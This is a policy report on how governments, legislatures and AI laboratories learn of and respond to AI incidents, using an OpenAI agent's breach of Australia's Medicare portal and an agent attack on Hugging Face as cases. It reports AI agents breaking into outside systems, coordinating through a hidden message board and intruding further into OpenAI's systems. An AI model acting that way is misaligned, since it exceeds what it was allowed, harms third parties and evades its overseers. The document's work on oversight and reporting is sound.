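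The dispute affects who gets told. At least nine committees have some claim to hear about an AI incident, counting those involved through the April briefings, the three bills and the older rules. Congress had a similar problem with covert action in the 1970s, when up to eight committees were entitled to reports and presidents complained about leaks. In 1980 it cut the number to two. A single AI panel would give laboratories and agencies one place to call, and its staff could learn enough to question what they hear. But a single chair, or a panel too comfortable with the industry, could then keep bad news from everyone else.

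New laws will be harder to pass than new investigations will be to open. President Trump has opposed further rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lieu, who in January will become chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

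A committee with subpoena power can demand answers with only its own majority's support. It could ask Google when the company first learned about the Gemini incident of May, or ask OpenAI when the company told the agencies whose websites its agents had visited. The answers would come months late, but they would show which companies had been slow to find out and which had kept quiet.

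## Telling other governments and parliaments outside the United States

Congress can force an American laboratory to answer questions, but if the laboratory's AI agent breaks into a system abroad, the victim's government often can't, and it may hear of the break-in only if the company decides to tell it. Abigail Bradshaw, head of Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, told a parliamentary inquiry that her agency was learning of AI agents' escapes "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*.

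The European Union has its own reporting duties, but few countries have anything similar. A group led from Beijing and Cambridge examined public information on 24 countries for the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Fewer than 30% of them, at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

### Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach

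An OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare in June 2026. OpenAI knew about the breach by August and told Australia on 10 September, by writing to a public email address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Services Australia then took four days to investigate and tell the Signals Directorate, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. About a week before the email, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who may not have known about the breach, although people in his company did.

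Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about two weeks after the email arrived. A parliamentary committee on AI then called Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear (*OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither planned to attend, though Anthropic asked for another date. An Australian committee can summon a witness who is in Australia, but it has no practical way to enforce a summons in California. A British parliamentary committee had the same problem in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook repeatedly declined to appear.

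Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the delay was partly because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). When members asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

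The first reason doesn't justify much delay, since Services Australia could have searched its own records while OpenAI finished its investigation. Kwon accepted this and said OpenAI now gives notice even when it has only partial information. The week before, it had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The second reason is more understandable, because technical staff are usually the right people to repair a portal. But a public inbox is a poor way to reach them, and they may not know which other agencies to warn.

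Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and that the company had found no further cases there. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, OpenAI was reviewing its tests back to November 2025 and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the committee that it had looked for Australian government cases and found none. As far as is known, committee members had no transcripts to check either company's answers against.

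Australian parliamentary committees can hear evidence in private and can treat a leak of it as contempt. Private hearings would suit questions about an unrepaired flaw. No private session about the Medicare breach is publicly known, so the committee may have relied entirely on what the companies were willing to say in public.

The government also ran its own review through the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, covered what AI companies should report, how agencies share the news, and whether existing penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Those reasons could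 justify withholding details of weaknesses in government systems, but they hardly justify withholding which officials learned of the breach and when.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation as saying that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Reporters described this more strongly, as compulsory reporting. For example, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. Ministers have since promised a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", and they plan to introduce a bill in 2027. They have not specified a deadline in hours or days.

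The review also suggested protecting companies that report promptly, as Australia's "limited use" rules do by restricting how agencies can use information from victims of cyberattacks. It also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. Australian police had told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government had known about the breach for weeks, so once again an agency had the information but did not pass it on in the right form.

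Even a late notice was useful. By the end of September the Australian government had ordered departments to review the security of their outdated systems (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome compulsory reporting, and conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. A reporting law should work reasonably well on companies like these, which want Australian customers and data centres, but it would have less influence over a company with no business in Australia.

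### How Britain would handle the same news

Suppose an AI agent run by a Californian laboratory disrupts computers at several English hospitals. No British law specifically requires the laboratory to report this to the British government. The hospitals may have to report the disruption under cybersecurity regulations from 2018, but they might not know that an AI agent caused it.

Once ministers heard of the incident, they could meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR). The prime minister or another senior minister chairs these meetings, and one department normally leads the response while the Cabinet Office coordinates the others. COBR meets according to how serious an emergency is, whatever its cause, so it could deal with the hospitals immediately. But it has no legal powers of its own, and no rule requires ministers to invite the opposition, the laboratory or the hospitals.

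If existing powers were not enough, the government could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, so Parliament would decide within about a week whether to keep them. But the government didn't use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it would probably avoid using it in an AI incident too.

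Ministers would want to know what the model could do next. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, could be very helpful if it had already tested the model. It tests models by agreement with the companies, and had access to Mythos Preview in April, but it can't compel a company to hand one over. It might never have seen a model that the company used only internally.

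Parliament's closed oversight would come later, through the Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both houses, and Parliament appoints them. They hear secret evidence about MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which would probably help the hospitals, so the committee could ask what the centre knew. However, the committee generally can't examine an operation still under way unless the government agrees. It also wasn't set up to oversee the AI Security Institute.

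The prime minister can also remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports before publication, and this can take a long time. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, but it did not come out until July 2020, after a general election.

Under a better-known British convention, which governments have accepted since 2011, the House of Commons should have a chance to debate military action before it starts, except in an emergency. Courts cannot enforce conventions. In 2013 the Commons voted against air strikes on Syria, and David Cameron gave up the plan. In 2018 Theresa May's government decided on its own that the exception applied and joined strikes on Syria without a debate. She explained the decision to the Commons two days after the strikes, arguing that the operation had needed speed and secrecy.

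The convention would apply to the hospital incident only if Britain planned to respond with armed force, and it doesn't clearly cover a cyberattack in reply. Members would probably learn about the incident from a minister's statement or an urgent question, which the Speaker can require a minister to answer the same day if the House is sitting. Ministers might also brief the leader of the opposition in confidence, as they did shortly before the strikes on Yemen in January 2024. Such a briefing resembles a call to the Gang of Eight, but it depends on custom and goodwill.

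### Chinese reports go to Chinese officials

China has much shorter deadlines than the American states. Under rules that took effect on 1 November 2025, a company or agency running critical infrastructure has one hour to report a cybersecurity incident above a certain severity. Most other network operators have four hours. An incident qualifies if, for example, it involves the loss of more than a million people's personal data or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest later.

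These duties mainly concern the affected network. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into a foreign server and caused no trouble in China, the laboratory might not have to report it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content they discover, but an agent's escape may not involve any.

Chinese authorities have started planning for worse events. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee followed in September 2025 with emergency guidelines for generative AI services. These sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases:

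1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

A severity scale lets a duty officer decide how far up to send the news without waiting for a full explanation. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards agreed in advance for each level of danger. At present, a company can easily keep what it finds about its models' capabilities to itself. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

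None of these rules gives another country a right to be told. Without that right, other countries may be told late, as happened with SARS. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, and China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. China built much of its present emergency system in the years after that, but faster reporting to Beijing would help other countries only if Beijing then told them.

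### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed, at least on paper, on a way to communicate about AI incidents. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government used nearly the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

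The dialogue between the United States and China lets officials exchange views at planned meetings, while the separate incident channel should let either government warn the other at any hour. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that neither government has specified which incidents the channel covers or what each must share, and that the White House gave no starting date.

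Outside experts have suggested how the planned US-China channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. OpenAI's agents might have triggered several calls in one summer under Triolo's threshold and none under Chan's. Triolo thought technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could run the channel, while Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson said an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both presidents.

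Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a way to make its own companies report. The United States has no federal law requiring this. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power station, the White House might know less about it than the power station's engineers did. The American official answering the phone would then have to call the laboratory and rely on it to answer frankly.

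Each side also has reasons to keep quiet. An honest warning could reveal how capable a secret model is, and a rival might mistake an accident for an attack. The risk of that mistake is also the best argument for having the channel, because quickly telling the rival "this was ours, and we are stopping it" could prevent retaliation.

It is unclear whether the November meeting took place, and there is no public record of anyone using the channel. Even a working channel helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments "need a habit of talking". Regular test calls about minor incidents would be one way to build that habit.

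### The nuclear convention of 1986

Governments have previously agreed on a duty to warn each other. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and Sweden asked Moscow what had happened. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on such notification the year before. If an accident releases, or probably will release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country, the state involved must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must first give the time, place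 and nature of the accident, then details such as the cause and the weather as they become available. It must also answer affected countries' requests for more information or consultation, as far as is reasonable.

AI lacks most of the conditions that made this practical:

| | Nuclear accident | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows at home | The government licenses or runs the plant | Perhaps only the laboratory |
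| Detection abroad | Other countries can measure the radiation | The victim may notice nothing, or not know whose agent it was |
| Trigger | A release that could matter for safety across a border | No agreed threshold |
| Likely victims | Mostly countries downwind | Anyone with a computer online |
| Whom to call | Named contacts in each country and at the IAEA | No equivalent body or worldwide list |
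| Risk of sharing | The basic facts reveal little about a reactor's design | Details may reveal a method of attack or a secret capability |

The most important difference is probably how easily other governments can detect the incident themselves. The Soviet Union could not hide Chernobyl for long, so it had little secrecy to lose by giving an early warning. OpenAI could have said nothing about Medicare, and Australia might never have found out.

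Even for nuclear accidents, the duty to notify is limited. The convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for a state that stays silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that had probably come from the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no country has admitted to the release. The amounts were small enough in most of Europe that the convention may not have required a warning, but the case shows that countries can detect a release and still not get an explanation.

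Governments could copy the easiest parts without a general AI treaty. Each could name an office that is staffed at all hours, and laboratories could agree to send it the time of the incident, the system affected and a contact name before they know anything else. OpenAI's message about Medicare would then have gone to a duty officer instead of a public inbox.

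## Arrangements for acting fast and answering for it afterwards

Even if Australia had had a duty officer, someone at OpenAI would still have had to decide that the Medicare breach was worth a call. Some arrangements settle such decisions in advance, so nobody has to argue about them during an emergency. Others let people act quickly and require them to explain their decisions later.

### Warnings with a fixed list of recipients

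The United States has had a system for its most urgent warnings, called CRITIC (Critical Information Communications), since 1959. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified report which found that in its first year the system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The most detailed public description dates from 1979, so the system may have changed. Any government official could then write a warning, but only the NSA could send it on. An automated system delivered it to everyone on the list at once, ahead of less urgent messages.

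CRITIC is fast because nobody has to work out whom to tell. It can still fail if the person who sees the danger doesn't think it's urgent, or if the NSA holds the message back.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting the system for a hypothetical project in which the US government takes over the development of the most advanced AI. Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders:

- at regular intervals, such as every quarter;
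- whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set amount;
- whenever a model showed one of the dangerous abilities on a list.

Staff would have to report an AI ability well before it was dangerous enough to stop the project, giving leaders time to prepare. The reports would go to a board of technical experts, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's own audit and risk teams. The proposal does not list legislators as recipients, although Congress would give the board its powers.

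Junior staff could also halt a training run by asking a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model, so that it couldn't manipulate them. The staff might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would be told within several more hours, and the board would decide when to resume. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. A saboteur or a nervous employee could waste some expensive computing time, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

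These rules would have helped OpenAI in June only if the list had covered the right behaviour. On 27 June, responders recognised the agents' message board but let the hacking test continue. The list would have needed to include agents passing notes, which was the real warning, but not all hacking, which would have triggered constant alerts. The message board might eventually have appeared in a quarterly report, but the attack began two weeks after responders recognised it.

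### An incident regime in three phases

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a trigger based on the developer's own claims about a model rather than a list of dangers. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model poses no serious threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. Suppose the developer had claimed that its safeguards resist jailbreaks, then found that someone had got past them to plan a phishing attack on the staff of an electricity grid. The developer could identify this as an incident by comparing what happened with its claim, without estimating whether the attack could succeed.

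In the second phase, the developer would tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. It could use an emergency phone line or a short form describing the events, their effects and the steps it had taken. The agency would coordinate any containment, in this example by warning grid operators. Once the danger had passed, the agency would investigate the cause, with access to the developer's records and some access to the model. It could then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

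Ortega took most of this from other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on their severity. In 2024 a plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. Genetic engineering laboratories must report an organism that escapes containment within 24 hours, even if nobody falls ill. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and a separate agency writes the safety rules, so the investigators don't have to judge their own rules. Ortega would instead give both jobs to one agency.

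A developer could avoid reporting incidents by making as few claims as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But with a broad claim, staff would again have to judge whether a strange event mattered, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve. The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would miss an incident in which every agent ran on an unreleased model.

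### Staged notice and the Medicare breach

A developer can usually state the bare facts within 24 hours but may need weeks to explain them. If one deadline covers both, developers will either miss it or guess at the explanation. Staged notice sets a separate deadline for each. OpenAI did something similar after the attack on Hugging Face. It published a short notice, an update eight days later and a full report in August, but it had not committed to a date for the report.

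Suppose a law required three steps, with deadlines invented for this example:

1. Within 24 hours of discovery, the developer tells the affected party and a government duty officer when the incident happened, which system the agent entered and whom to call.
2. Within seven days of discovery, it sends both of them the relevant records and says what it still doesn't know.
3. Within 30 days of the first alert, it publishes an account.

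OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach sometime in August, so the table shows the earliest and latest possible dates. The numbers in brackets are days since the breach on 18 June.

| | What happened | Staged notice, if OpenAI found it on 1 August | Staged notice, if OpenAI found it on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia hears | 10 September (84) | 2 August (45) | 1 September (75) |
| The Signals Directorate hears | 14 September (88) | 2 August (45) | 1 September (75) |
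| Records arrive | Unknown | 8 August (51) | 7 September (81) |
| The public hears | About 24 September (98) | 1 September (75) | 1 October (105) |

The first alert would have reached Australia between nine and 39 days sooner. The duty officer would have saved another four days by telling the Signals Directorate at once. Richard Marles would probably have known about the breach before he met Sam Altman in early September. If the portal's access logs were kept for only 90 days, Services Australia had six days left to save them when the real email arrived.

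A deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the 44 to 74 days OpenAI took to find the breach. If OpenAI had searched its transcripts every week and recognised the breach in them, Australia could have heard by 26 June, on day eight. Better detection would have saved at least another 37 days, and perhaps 67.

If OpenAI found the breach on 31 August, the publication deadline would have fallen a week after Anthony Albanese told the public, so it might have achieved nothing. He could still have spoken before the deadline, but a company might treat the last permitted day as the normal date. A company could also send a prompt alert and then delay handing over the records, so an agency would need the power to demand them.

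### Asking someone else to approve a delay

A fixed publication date needs an exception for details that would help attackers, and a company with something to hide shouldn't be able to grant it to itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, adopted a rule in 2023 that addresses this for listed companies. A company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The Attorney General can postpone disclosure by up to 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and then by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 days on national security grounds alone. After that, only the SEC can allow more time.

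AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delaying public disclosure on 9 May and again on 5 June, and the company disclosed the theft on 12 July. Its filing gave the dates of both approvals, so people could at least see afterwards who had approved the delay.

The four days start only when the company decides the incident is material, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding. The Attorney General serves the president, and may have his own reasons to keep an incident quiet if the victim is a federal agency. The rule would cover few of the 2026 incidents, since it applies only to companies that file reports with the SEC and mainly concerns break-ins to their own systems.

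The procedure would suit AI incidents better than the rule does. A laboratory that wanted to delay publication would have to persuade an official, who would put the reasons in writing and set an end date. The delay should apply only to publication, not to the first alert.

### Emergency powers that lapse

Officials may also need to restrict a model before anyone has time to debate the restriction. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to limit emergency powers in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), which was about terrorism. The president could act alone for only a week or so, until legislators could meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further extension would last two months and need a larger majority, starting at 60%, then 70%, then 80% for every extension after that. South Africa's constitution has a simpler rule, which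 requires 60% for every extension after the first.

Ackerman's timetable would have required Congress to vote on the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by about 19 June, 11 days before the controls ended. To win the vote, officials would have had to give legislators a reason for the suspension more than six weeks before five senators wrote to ask for one.

Other law professors objected to Ackerman's scheme. David Cole thought that legislators would be a weak check, because emergency measures often fall on unpopular minorities with few votes. This is less worrying for AI, since a suspended model has many paying customers who can complain to their representatives. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge opposed separating emergencies from ordinary constitutional law at all.

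Experience supports Ackerman's view that renewal must be difficult. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which he can do alone. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

But requiring rising majorities suits temporary dangers better than lasting ones. A company can repair a jailbreak in weeks, whereas a model that can design a pathogen will be just as dangerous in a year. Under the 80% rule, 21 senators could end the restriction on that model. Ackerman would presumably answer that Congress should deal with a lasting danger through an ordinary law, and that the temporary order would give it several months to pass one.

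### The outside review of the Hugging Face attack

After an emergency, someone outside the company can check whether its account is true. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe how they did this for the attack on Hugging Face. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days on site and published on 26 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

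OpenAI originally invited the reviewers for two days. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit added a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had spoken to nine researchers in some depth. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, so a two-day review would have given the public a worse account.

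The agreement limited them to seven questions about the models' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. They could not judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but it couldn't stop them describing the agreement's broad terms. They state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

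The reviewers could not run the model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, and made mistakes that the reviewers missed for some time. The attacking agents had also broken further into OpenAI's systems before the company copied the message board on 20 July. The reviewers thought it unlikely that any of them had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

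They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about this makes the report more credible, but reviewers who depend on a company's invitation will always face this conflict.

METR had already said that a full investigation should let outsiders run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggested publishing narrower findings first. The August review was a good example of such findings, but nobody outside OpenAI is known to have completed a full investigation.

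Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft maker limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune (2026), which reported his comparison, called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. Courts can already compel some of it. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state can use the lawsuit to demand documents that OpenAI never offered to METR, although this may take years.

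### Evaluators who are already inside

An outside team that arrives after an incident first has to learn how the company works. Embedded evaluators avoid this by working inside the company beforehand. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that embedded evaluators would also see problems sooner, because outsiders previously tested models shortly before release, and the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before that stage.

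In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic had sought much more control over what evaluators could publish but became more open during the talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, still needs approval to publish.

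OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own tests.

The terms of the two longer projects can be compared with those of the August review:

| | Hugging Face review | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
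|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people, six days | Six people, from October | Six people, four months |
| Main limits | Could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal chat; must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined details | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
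| How the team can respond | State whether important cuts remain unexplained | Dispute a cut publicly without revealing its content | Explain how a cut affects its conclusions |

Anthropic's exclusion of legally privileged information matters most after an incident. Companies often investigate through their lawyers, as OpenAI did in July, so the evaluators may not be able to see the best evidence.

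OpenAI's restrictions on talking to staff are a bigger problem for early warning. In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An engineer who had seen the agents' message board in May would have been one such employee. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

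Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The secret would then be a shallow one, because readers would know that something was missing.

Nuclear power offers a stronger model. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. A plant can't choose its inspectors or end their stay, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may do. The companies' agreements with evaluators should at least specify whether an evaluator who sees an agent enter a third party's server may warn the owner, because otherwise the evaluator has to keep quiet like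 everyone else who has been informed.

### Audits under the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September promises outside review in general terms. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to run them, and to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An independent committee would oversee the control teams. According to iDNES.cz (2026), the companies have since agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due about two weeks after that, so the president may receive them before the committee has examined much.

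The accord schedules reviews for set dates, so they can find weaknesses before an incident exposes them. But it is voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no legal penalty. Its loose wording may also let companies count a narrow study as an audit. OpenAI presents its new assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord, but six weeks on one set of tests wouldn't show whether the company tells victims promptly. An auditor could check that by choosing ten past incidents and comparing the date staff found each one with the date the affected party heard about it.

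### Rehearsing the call

People follow a procedure faster if they have practised it. The State Department holds regular CRITIC drills to practise delivering a simulated warning in under ten minutes. Plans for AI are vaguer. According to MeriTalk, NIST says tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined emergency, could help it find gaps in its guidance, but has set no deadlines.

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed AI crises using a method called "The Day After", in which players receive a scenario and debate what the government should do. In a 2025 scenario called Robot Insurgency, players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers and faced cyberattacks from an unknown source. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government or AI agents acting on their own.

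The real committee on which RAND based these roles has no seats for laboratories, victims or members of Congress. Omitting them makes the exercise realistic, but it also excludes the people most likely to know whose agents are responsible. OpenAI and Hugging Face settled that question in July by comparing their records. A more useful exercise would include a laboratory's on-call engineer and the owner of a hacked server, and test whether officials could reach them at night. It would also include a legislator from each party, to test whether someone outside the executive could improve the decision in the time available.

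Another RAND report, published in 2025, divides preparation for a loss of control over AI into detection, escalation and containment. Exercises for senior officials mostly practise the last two, because the players already know that something is wrong. But slow detection caused most of the delay in 2026. A laboratory could rehearse detection too, by planting a fake intrusion among its test transcripts without telling the staff who review them, and timing how long they take to find it and call the supposed victim.
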